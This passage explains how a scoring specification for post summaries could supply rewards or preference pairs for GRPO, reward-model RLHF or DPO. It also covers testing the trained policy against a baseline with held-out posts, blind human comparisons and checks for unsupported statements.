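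GRPO could use these totals, divided by ten, as rewards. For RLHF with a reward model, people would compare summaries using the specification, and the reward model would be trained on their choices. For DPO, each pair would consist of the best and worst of several summaries of the same post, as scored with the specification. Developers could discard pairs less than one point apart and show people a sample of the discarded pairs to find out whether the specification omits a difference that readers notice.

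The test set should contain posts that were not used in training or in writing the specification. For each post, three people who have not seen the specification would read it and two summaries, shown in random order, and say which summary they would rather have been given. One summary would come from the policy trained using the specification, and the other from a policy trained with the same method on overall choices between the same outputs. This would test whether the specification had helped, which a comparison with the untrained model could not do. With 300 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a 56% win rate would be fairly good evidence of an improvement.

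A separate group would check each summary for unsupported statements, because readers who like a summary may overlook its errors. The developers should record who made each choice so they can tell careless judges from those with a consistent preference, such as for more detail. If scores under the specification rise but readers prefer the other policy, the developers should first look for a missing criterion or a badly chosen weight. After any revision they will need new test posts, because the old ones will have influenced the specification.
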